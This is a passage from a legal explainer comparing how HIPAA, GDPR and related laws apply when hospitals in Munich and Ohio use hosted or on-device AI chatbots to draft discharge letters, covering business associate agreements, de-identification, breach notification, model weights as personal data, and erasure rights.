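A provider can also train on de-identified data, meaning data stripped of whatever could identify the patient, because HIPAA does not restrict these data. Under section 164.502(d), reproduced on the website of the law firm Bricker Graydon, a hospital may give PHI to a business associate to be de-identified even if the hospital will never use the result. If the BAA permits this, the provider can strip the identifiers from thousands of letters and train on what remains. Morgan Lewis reports that many AI companies' BAAs now contain such permissions, so a hospital that objects has to find the clause and remove it.

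A BAA resembles the processor contract under Article 28 of GDPR. One difference is that GDPR requires the processor to allow audits, while HIPAA gives customers no right to audit or to see security documents. The Ohio hospital can negotiate for both rights. It should also check which products the agreement covers, since a provider may sign a BAA for only some of its services. OpenAI publishes a HIPAA guide on this point.

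### Sending no more than necessary

Covered entities and business associates must make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The rule exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, so the hospital can include as much detail as it likes in its letter to the family doctor. A chatbot company is not a health care provider, so the exemption as worded does not cover the prompt, even though the letter is part of the patient's treatment.

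The doctor therefore has to be more selective with the chatbot than with the colleague who will read the letter. The model needs the diagnosis, the medicines and the follow-up plan, but not the insurance number, and probably not a psychiatric note from ten years ago. The doctor would find it hard to justify pasting in the whole chart just to save time.

If a doctor writes a morning's discharge letters in one long chat, the conversation history sent with the fifth request includes the first four patients' details, which cannot be necessary for the fifth letter. A memory feature can have the same effect across separate chats. Starting a new chat for each patient, with memory switched off, avoids both problems. GDPR's data minimisation rule leads to a similar result, although it has no exemption for treatment.

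### Risk analysis and safeguards

Under the Security Rule, the hospital and the provider must each start with a risk analysis, an "accurate and thorough assessment" of the threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic PHI.

For an AI tool, Morgan Lewis recommends mapping where the data come from, where the system stores them (even briefly) and who can see them, including subcontractors. A hospital that asked only about saved chats would miss the abuse-monitoring logs and the prompt cache. A hospital would also have to redo the map when the product changes, for example when the provider adds a memory feature.

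After the analysis come safeguards of three kinds:

- Administrative safeguards are about people and procedures. Someone has to be responsible for security, staff need training, and the organisation needs plans for incidents and for restoring lost data.
- Physical safeguards protect buildings, workstations and storage media, from the provider's data centre to the laptop on the ward.
- Technical safeguards are built into the systems. They include control of access, records of activity, checks of users' identities and protection of messages in transit.

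The rule describes most of these in general terms, so that a small practice and a hospital chain can meet them in different ways. It labels some of its specifications "required" and others "addressable". An organisation can depart from an addressable specification, such as encryption, if it documents why the measure is not reasonable and appropriate in its case and adopts an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable.

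In January 2025, HHS proposed ending this distinction. Two lawyers, Higgins and Hafkey, write in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) that the proposal would make all the specifications mandatory and expand the requirements for encryption and multi-factor authentication. It would also require a technology inventory, a network map, annual penetration tests and vulnerability scans every six months. Hospitals would have to obtain written verification at least once a year that their business associates use certain technical safeguards, which would partly make up for the missing right to audit.

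The proposed changes are not yet binding, so the Security Rule still applies as HHS last amended it in 2013. HHS has moved its target for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists the proposal among its "long-term actions". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that HHS will adopt only some of the changes, probably the less controversial ones that reduce risk the most.

### Breach notification

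A business associate must report every security incident it becomes aware of, including failed attempts. Since attackers probe large services constantly, HHS lets the parties agree on how often and in how much detail to report minor incidents. A contract cannot loosen the stricter rules for breaches of unsecured PHI, meaning PHI that is neither destroyed nor encrypted to HHS's standard.

HIPAA presumes that a use or disclosure the Privacy Rule does not permit is a breach. The organisation can rebut the presumption by showing a low probability that someone has compromised the PHI. It has to consider at least four factors:

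1. what the PHI contains, and how easily someone could identify the patient from it
2. who received or used it
3. whether that person actually acquired or viewed it
4. how far the organisation has reduced the risk since

If the presumption stands, the provider must tell the hospital without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. The hospital must tell the patients, also within 60 days of discovery. It must report to HHS at the same time if the breach affects 500 people or more, and otherwise once a year. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the hospital must also inform the news media there.

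GDPR's breach notification rules are faster and more selective than HIPAA's. A controller has 72 hours to notify the regulator of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, and must tell those affected only if the risk is high. A patient in Ohio may wait two months for a letter about a fairly minor breach that a patient in Munich might never hear about, although the regulator there would know within days.

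### Removing identifiers from a letter

If the hospital de-identifies the text before sending it, the provider is not a business associate for that text, and the hospital needs no BAA. Section 164.514 of the Privacy Rule describes two ways to de-identify it.

The first, called Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members. The list, as published by UC Davis Health, includes names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers, device serial numbers, most places smaller than a state, and all parts of dates relating to the patient except the year. It ends with "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

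The other way to de-identify data is expert determination. According to Health Information & the Law's *De-Identified Health Information*, a statistical expert has to conclude that there is no more than a "very small risk" that the expected recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "very small." Experts usually assess a fixed dataset, but for a chatbot they would have to assess the filtering process, because doctors write new text every day.

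Both methods work better on tables than on letters. A hospital can delete a table's column of birth dates, but a letter may give the birth date in its first line and mention in the fourth paragraph that the patient fell at her sister Carol's house in Dayton on Thanksgiving. HHS's *Methods for De-identification of PHI* (2021) makes no exception for free text, so the hospital must remove listed identifiers wherever they appear. HHS also warns that details not on the list can identify a patient. For example, a record that describes a patient as a former president of the state university would identify the person when combined with almost any other information.

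Safe Harbor also removes information that the model needs. A discharge letter contains many dates, such as those of the operation, the last antibiotic dose and the follow-up appointment. The hospital's software can replace each date with a placeholder and restore it afterwards, but then the model cannot detect that the appointment falls before the last dose.

If a letter contains 20 identifiers and the software catches each with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Nearly one letter in five would still contain an identifier. A hospital that relies on such software should still sign a BAA with the chatbot provider, so that any identifiers the software misses don't go to a company with no contract.

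HIPAA is less strict than GDPR when the filter works. The hospital may keep a code that links the letter to the patient, provided it does not derive the code from information about the patient or disclose how to re-identify them. The text then counts as de-identified and falls outside HIPAA. Under GDPR, the coded letter would remain personal data for the hospital that holds the key.

### Servers outside the United States

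HIPAA has no equivalent of GDPR's Chapter V rules on international data transfers. HHS confirms in an FAQ that a hospital may use a cloud company that stores PHI abroad if the hospital signs a BAA with the company and follows the other HIPAA rules. HIPAA has no list of approved countries and does not require the hospital to examine foreign surveillance law as a separate step.

Location does matter in the risk analysis. HHS cites the greater number of documented hacking attempts in some countries and the difficulty of enforcing privacy and security protections overseas. A BAA with a company that has no assets in the United States may offer little protection in practice. Some state Medicaid contracts are stricter than HIPAA and forbid contractors to send patient data abroad.

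A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 comes closer to a transfer ban. It restricts giving "countries of concern", or people and companies tied to them, access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. As issued, the rule names China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. For health data, "bulk" means data on more than 10,000 Americans within twelve months, while the threshold for human genomic data is 100.

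The rule bans data brokerage with these recipients, including selling or licensing access to the data. An agreement to buy services is a restricted transaction, allowed only if the parties meet federal security requirements. If a hospital that discharges 15,000 patients a year hired a chatbot company in China to draft all its letters, it would pass the threshold within months. The security requirements are meant to keep the foreign company from seeing identifiable data in readable form. An ordinary hosted model could hardly meet them, for the same technical reason that the EDPB found no effective safeguard in its Use Case 6.

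The Justice Department's rule applies to bulk health data even if the hospital has anonymised, de-identified or encrypted them. A set of de-identified letters can therefore be outside HIPAA and still be subject to the restrictions on sending it to China. The Department was concerned that a foreign government could combine large data sets and identify the patients.

### The Ohio letter

Suppose the Ohio hospital chooses an American provider with servers in the United States. The Justice Department's rule is then unlikely to matter unless one of the provider's subcontractors has ties to a listed country. The hospital signs a business associate agreement (BAA) before the first doctor logs in. It strikes out a clause that would let the provider de-identify the letters for its own use and adds a right to see the provider's yearly security report.

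In its risk analysis, the hospital finds that the provider keeps logs for 30 days and that the memory feature is on by default. It accepts the logs, which the BAA covers, and turns the memory feature off. It gives each doctor a separate login and tells staff to start a new chat for each patient. The letters need their dates, so the hospital does not attempt full de-identification. Its software replaces the name and record number with placeholders, which helps show that the hospital sends only what is necessary, but the text is still PHI.

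The doctor now writes the letter in ten turns, as before, and under HIPAA, all ten requests are permitted disclosures to a business associate. Individual letters require no further paperwork.

While the hospital's system is down, a doctor finishes a letter in a personal chatbot account and includes the patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis in the prompt. The hospital has no business associate agreement (BAA) for that account, so HIPAA does not permit the disclosure and presumes it is a breach.

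A colleague reports it on March 1, 2027. The four factors do not help the hospital much, because the prompt names the patient, the provider has promised the hospital nothing, and the provider's servers have certainly acquired the text. The doctor can delete the chat, and the hospital can ask the provider to confirm in writing that nobody viewed it and that it will not be used for training. Without that confirmation, the hospital would struggle to show a low probability that the information was compromised. It would have to write to the patient by April 30, 2027, and include the case in its yearly report to HHS, due by the end of February 2028.

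### When patients use their own chatbots

The patient may also paste the letter into a chatbot at home, perhaps to ask what the medicines are for. HIPAA does not apply to that chat, even though the same text was PHI in the hospital's account, because the patient is not a covered entity and the company is working for the patient rather than for the hospital.

If a hospital offers a chatbot through its patient portal, the company behind the chatbot acts for the hospital and is a business associate. If the same company sells a nearly identical chatbot directly to the public, HIPAA does not cover that version, even if it has the same name.

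HHS's new Privacy Rule will make it easier for patients to move their records into such products. HHS published the rule on November 19, 2026, and it takes effect on January 19, 2027 (Government Accountability Office report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*). Covered entities have until July 19, 2027, to comply (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*).

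From then on, a hospital must answer a patient's request for records as soon as practicable and within 15 calendar days, half the present limit. It can take one extension of up to 30 days if it explains the delay in writing within the first 15. It cannot charge patients to view or download their electronic records through a portal or an app, or impose a burdensome identity check if an easier one is practicable.

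This right of access clearly covers the finished discharge letter, but it is less certain to cover the ten-turn chat. Patients can see the records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them, and a chat used only to polish the wording is probably not such a record. The patient would have a better claim to the chat if the doctor had asked the model whether to change a dose and acted on the answer. The hospital would then have to retrieve the chat from the provider in time, so a BAA signed now should require the provider to respond well within 15 days.

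The rule also defines a "personal health application", which Pennic (2026) describes in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* as an app that the consumer directs and that no covered entity or business associate manages. Patients can ask to receive their electronic records through such an app if the hospital can produce them in that form, according to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026). A chatbot that imports medical records at the patient's request could fit the definition.

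Some patients need a way to bring their records together. Kristen Valdes, who runs a company that helps patients do this, told a conference that she had dealt with more than 40 patient portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease. A chatbot that could read all those records might detect a dangerous combination of medicines that no single hospital could see. But the hospital's HIPAA duties do not cover the copy held in the app. As records become easier to export, companies that HIPAA does not bind will hold more health data.

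Other laws cover part of this gap, including the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Health Breach Notification Rule, which applies to companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records. Such a record must be able to draw health information from multiple sources and must be managed, shared and controlled by or primarily for the individual. A chatbot that combines imported hospital records with fitness tracker data would probably qualify, but a general chatbot that someone once asked about a rash probably would not.

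Under the FTC's rule, a company commits a breach if it shares health records with an advertiser without the user's authorisation, even if it was not hacked. It then has to notify the user and the FTC. The FTC used the rule this way against GoodRx, a drug discount service, in 2023. But the rule only requires notice after a breach. It does not require a BAA or a risk analysis, or set a minimum necessary standard.

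Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in 2024, goes further. It requires companies to get consent before they collect or share consumer health data beyond what is needed for the service the person asked for. Selling the data requires a separate signed authorisation. People can ask for access and deletion, and they can sue under the state's consumer protection law. The act exempts PHI that HIPAA covers. It protects Washington residents and people whose data a company collects in Washington, so the patient in Ohio would normally have to rely on the FTC.

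A bill in Congress, the Health Information Privacy Reform Act (HIPRA), would extend federal protection to much of the health information that HIPAA does not cover. A Senate committee approved it 22 to 0 in July 2026. According to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a blog post by the health data software company Sahha, HHS would have 18 months from enactment to write privacy, security and breach rules for this information, with protections at least equal to HIPAA's. Companies could not give the data to government agencies without a warrant, subpoena or similar order.

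HIPRA would also require HHS to issue regulations, within a year of enactment, on how the minimum necessary standard applies to health information used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" an AI model. The word "operate" matters most for chatbots, because HHS might have to decide how much of a patient's history an app may send with a simple question.

The committee deleted the only duty that would have applied to health apps without new regulations. It would have required apps that generate wellness data, such as step counts, to tell users in plain language that HIPAA did not protect those data, and to let them opt out. The bill has not become law, and even if Congress passed it soon, the main protections would depend on rules that HHS has yet to write.

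## What GDPR and HIPAA still require when the model runs on the device

Suppose both hospitals stop using the hosted service. Each installs a small model and a chat app on its laptops and blocks the app from the internet. The doctors in Munich and Ohio write their discharge letters in ten turns, as before, and nothing leaves the laptops.

The Munich hospital makes no transfer because there is no outside recipient, and no chatbot company acts as its processor. At the Ohio hospital, running the model is a "use" of PHI inside the hospital rather than a "disclosure" to someone else. The software maker is not a business associate either. HHS explains in an FAQ that selling software does not make a company a business associate if it has no access to PHI.

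Both hospitals still handle patient data. GDPR covers any automated operation on personal data, on any computer, and HIPAA's Security Rule covers electronic PHI on a laptop as well as on a server.

| Removed | Reduced | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: a transfer route, with its assessment and checks | GDPR: notice to patients, which no longer has to mention a chatbot company or a transfer | GDPR: a purpose, a legal basis and an Article 9 condition |
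| GDPR: an Article 28 contract with a chatbot provider, and checks on its sub-processors | GDPR: the impact assessment, which has fewer companies and copies to cover | GDPR: data minimisation and accuracy |
| HIPAA: a BAA for inference | HIPAA: the risk analysis, for the same reason | GDPR and HIPAA: security of the laptop and everything stored on it |
| GDPR and HIPAA: dealing with breaches at the provider | HIPAA: the minimum necessary rule, which now limits only use inside the hospital | GDPR and HIPAA: reporting the hospital's own breaches, and answering patients' requests |

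Two German rules that complicated the Munich hospital's plan also matter much less. Section 393 of Book V of the Social Code restricts cloud computing, but the hospital no longer uses a cloud to run the model. Section 203 of the Criminal Code is now relevant only to outside technicians who can access the laptop.

The provider has no copy of the data for an intruder to steal or a court to demand, but a court can still order the hospital to produce its own.

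### What stays with the hospital

The Munich hospital needs the same legal basis and Article 9 condition as before. It can show more easily that the processing is necessary, because it no longer has to explain why an outside company should see the diagnosis. If managers later searched the saved chats to find out how fast each doctor works, they would have to justify this new purpose even though the chats had never left the building.

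Keeping data on the device fits well with confidentiality, data minimisation and storage limitation, according to the EDPS's *TechSonar reports* (2024), a survey of technology trends with a chapter on on-device AI. But the EDPS adds that it does not guarantee purpose limitation. Software on the device can still build a profile of the user that might later go to data brokers. It can also process more data than it needs if it works through everything it finds, as a hospital assistant would if it indexed every file on a ward laptop.

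The Ohio doctor has more freedom in what to paste because no chatbot company receives it, but the hospital must still limit each employee's use of PHI to what the job requires. Both doctors should keep starting a new chat for each patient. If a detail from the second patient's history ends up in the fifth patient's letter, the family doctor receives false information about the fifth patient and confidential information about the second.

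GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. If a draft letter gives a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg, the mistake is equally serious wherever the model runs. A small model may well make more such mistakes than a large hosted one, so a hospital that chooses it to protect privacy may have to check the letters more carefully.

The impact assessment is shorter because there are no provider logs or foreign surveillance laws to examine. A doctor in solo private practice may not need one, since an individual physician's handling of patient records does not count as large-scale processing under recital 91 of GDPR.

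The hospital has more security work because it now has to install updates, encrypt disks and decide who can log in, which the provider used to do. The EDPS warns that on-device AI makes individuals responsible for securing devices that may have limited protection, though in a hospital the IT department does this work.

The EDPS also writes that, ideally, only one copy of the data should exist. In separate tests, Murtuza and Jeong and colleagues found that local chat apps often keep more copies in logs, stored histories or backups. The hospital has to find these copies before it can erase them or control who reads them.

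If a thief takes the laptop from a doctor's car, the Ohio hospital does not have to notify anyone as long as it encrypted the disk to HHS's standard and the thief does not have the key. Otherwise the hospital will probably have to write to every patient whose letter was on the laptop. Lifespan, a Rhode Island health system, paid $1.04 million to settle with HHS in 2020 after someone stole an unencrypted laptop with information on more than 20,000 people.

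Under GDPR, the Munich hospital would have 72 hours to notify its regulator of the breach. The Council's position on the Digital Omnibus would extend this to 96 hours and require notification only if the breach was likely to cause a high risk, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus*.

### What brings the removed duties back

All of this depends on the connection being blocked. Many ordinary features of a chat app send data off the device, and the removed duties apply again to that data.

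| Feature | What it may send | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | The contents of working memory when the app failed, possibly including the open chat | The app's developer |
| Telemetry (automatic usage statistics) | Device identifiers, times, features used and sometimes text | The developer or an analytics company |
| Cloud backup | Chat files and logs | The backup company |
| History sync | Saved chats, so that they appear on the doctor's other devices | The developer or its cloud company |
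| Web search | Search terms that the model takes from the letter | A search company |
| Connected apps | Whatever the model passes to a calendar, mailbox or other service | The company behind each service |
| Remote support | The screen or the files, while a technician is connected | The support firm |

If a recipient gets patient details while working for the Munich hospital, the hospital needs an Article 28 contract with that recipient, and also a transfer route if the recipient is outside the EEA. In the same situation, the Ohio hospital needs a business associate agreement (BAA). HHS's FAQ on software companies gives the example of a company that is a business associate because it sees patient information while troubleshooting its own program.

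Some telemetry, such as a daily count of chats, contains no patient data, so the Ohio hospital can send it without a BAA. In Munich, the same count may be personal data about the doctor if it arrives with an identifier for the doctor's laptop.

The pattern is reversed for encrypted backups. If only the hospital holds the key, encryption is an effective safeguard for the Munich hospital's backup abroad, but the Ohio hospital still needs a business associate agreement with the backup company.

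Web search can send patient data off the device, which is easy to overlook. If the doctor asks whether a new blood thinner is safe for this patient, the model may search for the drug together with the patient's age and rare disease. The hospital could switch search off or have the model use a drug database stored on the laptop. A hybrid assistant, which hands some chats over to a server, can reveal far more at once because the server may receive the whole conversation history.

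The EDPS illustrates this kind of disclosure with the fictional Alice, who sleeps in an AI bed that monitors her vital signs. After a bad night, the bed emails the readings to the vendor and recommends a new mattress. Alice learns what the bed recorded only from her copy of the email.

### Private use and the household exemption

GDPR may impose no duties on someone using a chatbot at home, because Article 2(2)(c) exempts a person's "purely personal or household activity". Recital 18, part of GDPR's explanatory introduction, describes this as activity unconnected to professional or commercial activity, such as private correspondence or keeping an address book.

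GDPR's exemption for private activities depends on what the person is doing, so a woman who asks about her mother's symptoms is exempt whether she uses a hosted service or a model on her laptop. But under recital 18, GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for such activities. The provider of a hosted service therefore has duties towards the mother. If the model runs on the laptop and sends nothing out, there may be no one who has those duties.

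There is a good case for applying the exemption broadly to local chats. The Court of Justice refused it in *Lindqvist* (2003) to a church volunteer in Sweden who had described her colleagues on a web page, and in *Buivids* (2019) to a man who had posted a video of Latvian police officers on YouTube. Both had published information about other people online, but a chat on one laptop has no such audience. Regulators could also hardly inspect what people type at home.

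An EDPB statement on smart glasses, reproduced by Europrivacy, makes a similar distinction. Filming family or friends, or using the glasses for translation in a private setting, is exempt. Someone who posts the recording on a public social media account, or uses the glasses for professional or political activities, is a controller.

*Ryneš* (2014) supports a narrower reading of the exemption. After attacks on his house, František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, installed a camera that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite. The Court interpreted the exemption strictly and held that it did not cover a camera directed partly at public space, even though the recordings were stored at home on a hard disk that only Ryneš could access.

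The broad reading is probably right for questions that someone types about their own life and family. *Ryneš* matters more for assistants that record continuously. A person whose phone transcribed and analysed every conversation around them on a train would be in much the same position as the man with the camera, even if the recording never left the phone.

GDPR's household exemption does not cover processing personal data for work, so a landlord who uses a local model to summarise tenants' payment problems is a controller. If the Munich doctor finishes a discharge letter at home with a model on a private laptop, the hospital remains responsible for the letter even though it does not control the laptop.

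### Whether a developer that receives no data is a controller

If the user is exempt and no data leave the device, the developer is the only company that could be responsible under GDPR. The argument against treating the developer as a controller is that, like the maker of a word processor, it doesn't decide why or how anyone writes a particular letter.

Recital 78 supports this argument because it provides that producers of software "should be encouraged" to consider data protection when they design their products. If producers became controllers just by designing software, GDPR would already bind them and there would be no need to encourage them.

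On the other side, the Court of Justice has repeatedly found that an organisation can be a controller, alone or jointly with others, without seeing the data:

- In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German training company that ran a Facebook page received only anonymous visitor statistics. It was a joint controller because it had helped to set the criteria for those statistics.
- In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the Jehovah's Witnesses community in Finland was a joint controller of notes that members took while preaching door to door. The community had organised and encouraged the preaching.
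- In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian COVID-19 app, the Court held that a public health body that had commissioned the app could be a controller even though it had processed no data itself.
- In *IAB Europe* (2024), an advertising industry association was a joint controller because of a technical standard it had written for recording users' consent choices.

A chat app's developer similarly decides whether the app saves chats and whether memory is on by default, and can change both with an update.

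However, the processing in these cases also served the organisations' own aims, such as spreading a faith or promoting the sale of advertising. A developer that gets nothing back from the chats has no comparable interest in them. The Court also divides responsibility by operation. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site. The shop was a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

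On that approach, the developer of an ordinary chat app would probably be a controller for crash reports that it collects for its own purposes, but not for the drafting of the letter. A phone's built-in assistant that reads every message to suggest replies is a harder case, because the developer, rather than the user, may have decided that it should read them.

Regulators have not settled when a company counts as a controller or processor for data processed on the device. In guidelines on connected cars, the EDPB recommends processing data inside the vehicle and mentions the household exemption. It expects manufacturers to build secure applications "when they act" as controllers or processors, but does not say when they do. In its opinion on AI models, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB also leaves roles to a case-by-case assessment and tells companies to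 settle them before processing starts.

The Munich hospital cannot wait for an answer, because GDPR requires it, as the controller, to build data protection into its systems. It should therefore choose an app that lets it switch off logs and telemetry.

### Whether the weights themselves contain personal data

With a hosted service, the weights stay with the provider, but a hospital that installs a model on 400 laptops stores 400 copies of them. If the weights contain personal data from the training text, the hospital is storing information about people who were never its patients. This is the only way that running the model on the device might add to the hospital's duties.

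The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. The paper uses the invented name Mia Müller as an example. Training splits the name into the tokens "M", "ia", " Mü" and "ller" and adjusts numbers that represent how likely one token is to follow another in a given context, without storing the name itself.

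The Court's earlier cases concerned identifiers such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which point to a particular person or a person's property. The Hamburg Commissioner takes the view that word fragments and the relationships between them do not. The Danish data protection authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

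Google trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on about 4 trillion tokens, and at 4 bits per weight the model takes up 2.4 GB. That is about one bit of storage for every 200 tokens, or 150 words, so the model cannot contain most of its training text. It may still have memorised some passages, especially ones that occurred many times.

The Hamburg Commissioner acknowledged that researchers had extracted training text from models. But such attacks take expertise and money, and checking the results requires access to the training data. Under the Court's case law, a person is not identifiable if identification would take disproportionate effort or break the law. The paper argues that extracting training text could do both.

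The EDPB took a different view five months later. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and information can relate to a person even if it is encoded in a form that only a machine can read. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

1. that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
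2. that someone could obtain them, deliberately or by accident, by asking the model questions

Both tests take account of all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators have to apply them model by model. The opinion therefore rejects a general rule that models are anonymous, but it does not adopt a general rule that they are not.

The opinion is also stricter for the kind of model that people download. The EDPB distinguishes a model open only to a company's employees from a public one, which unknown people can attack by unknown methods. It adds that controls on a model's output may not reduce the risk of direct extraction from the weights. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also run them without the output filter that a hosted provider could apply.

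*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) disagrees with Hamburg, arguing that memorised data could make the model itself personal data. It adds that information keeps its legal protection even after someone puts it on the internet. The Swiss law firm VISCHER, in *Language models with and without personal data*, takes a position in between. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on which prompts are reasonably likely in a given application. For example, doctors who use a model only to draft letters would have no reason to ask it about strangers in the training data.

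The EDPB's approach deserves more weight than Hamburg's because it accounts for the extraction that researchers have demonstrated and because the national regulators adopted it together. VISCHER's argument can still help a hospital show that its own use carries little risk.

For the Munich hospital, the practical difference is whether it has to check the model before installing it. In Hamburg's view, storing the model does not matter under data protection law, and only the developer is responsible for any unlawful training. The hospital must still let patients exercise their rights over the model's inputs and outputs.

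The EDPB says that if the model is not anonymous, the hospital should assess whether the developer trained it unlawfully, by checking the source of the data and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* warns that this could take considerable effort. A hospital cannot inspect the training text of most models, so it will often have to rely on the developer's documents and public decisions.

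If a model was trained on unlawfully processed data, a regulator could, as a last resort, order the model erased. A provider that hosts the model could delete it from its own servers, but the developer of a downloadable model cannot recall the copies, so the hospital would need to know which laptops have one.

According to Cornelißen, the Council's position on the Digital Omnibus would tolerate leftover health data and other sensitive data in AI training sets only if the developer had not collected them deliberately. A developer that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's replies and away from third parties. This would run into the same difficulty, because the developer could hardly guarantee it for weights that others had already downloaded.

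None of this concerns the patient in the discharge letter, because drafting the letter does not change the model's weights. It would if the hospital trained the model further on its old letters. The Hamburg Commissioner notes that models trained further for a specific task sometimes reproduce their training data, and recommends using as little personal data as possible, preferably by replacing it with synthetic text. A hospital in Ohio should treat weights trained on its patients' letters as PHI unless it can show that nobody could extract the information.

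### Reading from and writing to the user's device

The ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law best known for cookie banners, protects the device itself. Article 5(3) requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or accesses information already there. Consent is not required when the storage or access is solely to transmit a communication, or is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested.

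EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, points out that the rule applies at the moment of access, whether or not the information is personal data. The rule can therefore bind a developer that is not a controller under GDPR.

The EDPB's Guidelines 2/2023 explain the scope of the cookie rule. According to Hunton's *EDPB publishes guidelines to clarify scope of EU cookie notice* (2023), storage and access each trigger the rule separately, and it covers some local processing if information then leaves the device. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) describes the EDPB's reading as very wide and notes that the final version of October 2024 changed little. The exceptions from consent matter most for on-device chatbots, but the EDPB states in the guidelines that it does not address them there.

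When a user downloads a chat app and chooses a model, storing several gigabytes of weights is strictly necessary to provide what the user asked for. So is saving the chat so that the user can continue it later. The exception would be much harder to justify for a browser that installed a model during a routine update when the user hadn't asked for an AI feature. An app that reads usage data from the device and sends it to the developer will usually need consent, because the app can answer questions without doing so.

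In November 2025 the Commission proposed splitting this rule in the Digital Omnibus. Access to a device would come under a new Article 88a of GDPR if it involved personal data, and would otherwise stay under the ePrivacy Directive (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). A new Article 88b would have made websites respect privacy choices that users set once in their browser.

EDRi objected that the split would replace one simple preventive rule with overlapping tests. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* predicts that the boundary will be hardest to draw for pseudonymous identifiers. For example, a developer that collected a random installation number from a chat app would have to work out whether it could identify the user before knowing which law applied.

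The Council removed both articles from its position of October 2026. Article 5(3) would still govern access to devices, but it would list six purposes that need no consent. According to Cornelißen, these include the functions of a service the user has requested, the technical security of the service or device, and anonymous, aggregated audience measurement. Users could refuse consent with one click, and nobody could ask them for it again for the same purpose for at least four months.

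Under that text, a developer could probably check a chat app for dangerous security flaws without consent. The developer might also be able to count the app's users, provided the figures were anonymous and it did not use them for anything else. Reading saved chats to train a new model would not fit any of the six purposes and would still need consent.

As of October 2026, Parliament was expected to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Even after a final agreement, the Council's text would give member states 24 months to change their national laws. Until then, the existing Article 5(3) applies to chat apps on phones and laptops.

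## Erasing conversations and controlling who can read them

If the model runs on a hospital's own laptops, the saved chats are there too, and the hospital has to delete and protect them itself. GDPR and HIPAA both require it to control who can read them, but only GDPR gives patients a general right to have them erased.

### When a patient can demand erasure

Article 17 of GDPR lets people demand that a controller erase their personal data, but only on one of six grounds, which the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) sets out:

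1. The controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
2. The person withdraws consent, and there is no other legal basis.
3. The person successfully objects to the processing, or objects to direct marketing.
4. The controller processed the data unlawfully.
5. EU or national law requires erasure.
6. An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

The first ground fits the Munich discharge letter best, because the hospital rarely needs the ten-turn chat that produced the letter once the doctor has signed it. The fourth ground would apply if the doctor had pasted the notes into a personal account without the hospital's permission.

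A controller can refuse to erase data that it needs for freedom of expression, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archiving, research or statistics, or for legal claims. If the patient is suing over a wrong dose in the letter, the hospital can keep the chat that shows how the mistake arose. A court can also order a company to keep chats that users have already deleted, as a US court ordered OpenAI to do in 2025.

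The controller must erase the data without undue delay and tell the person what it has done within a month of receiving the request. It can take two more months for complex or numerous requests if it explains the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and mention the right to complain to a regulator or go to court. Under Article 19, it must also report the erasure to everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

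In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities asked controllers how they handle erasure requests, and 764 replied. The authorities rated overall compliance as "average". More than a dozen reported problems with the exceptions to the right to erasure, which some controllers applied without looking at the individual case. The controllers described their own practices and each authority chose whom to ask, so the results are better evidence of which mistakes occur than of how common they are.

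### Records that a hospital has to keep

HIPAA gives patients the right to see their records and ask for corrections. The Ohio hospital has 60 days to act on a request, with one possible 30-day extension, and can refuse if the record is already accurate and complete. If it accepts a correction, it adds the new information to the record or links to it, and the old entry stays. It must also make reasonable efforts to inform people who hold the wrong version and may rely on it, which resembles the duty in Article 19 of GDPR. A chatbot provider has to return or destroy PHI when its contract ends, but it owes this duty to the hospital, not to the patient.

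Other laws forbid hospitals from deleting medical records too early. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, requires participating hospitals to keep records for at least five years, and some states require longer. Section 630f of the German Civil Code requires records to be kept for ten years after treatment ends. It also requires the original wording to remain visible when someone corrects an entry.

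These laws require hospitals in both cities to keep the finished letter, but normally not the drafts or a doctor's discarded notes. The Munich hospital should therefore not keep every chat for ten years just because it must keep every letter. The EDPB criticises a controller for a similar shortcut, applying the longest retention period for any of its activities to all of them.

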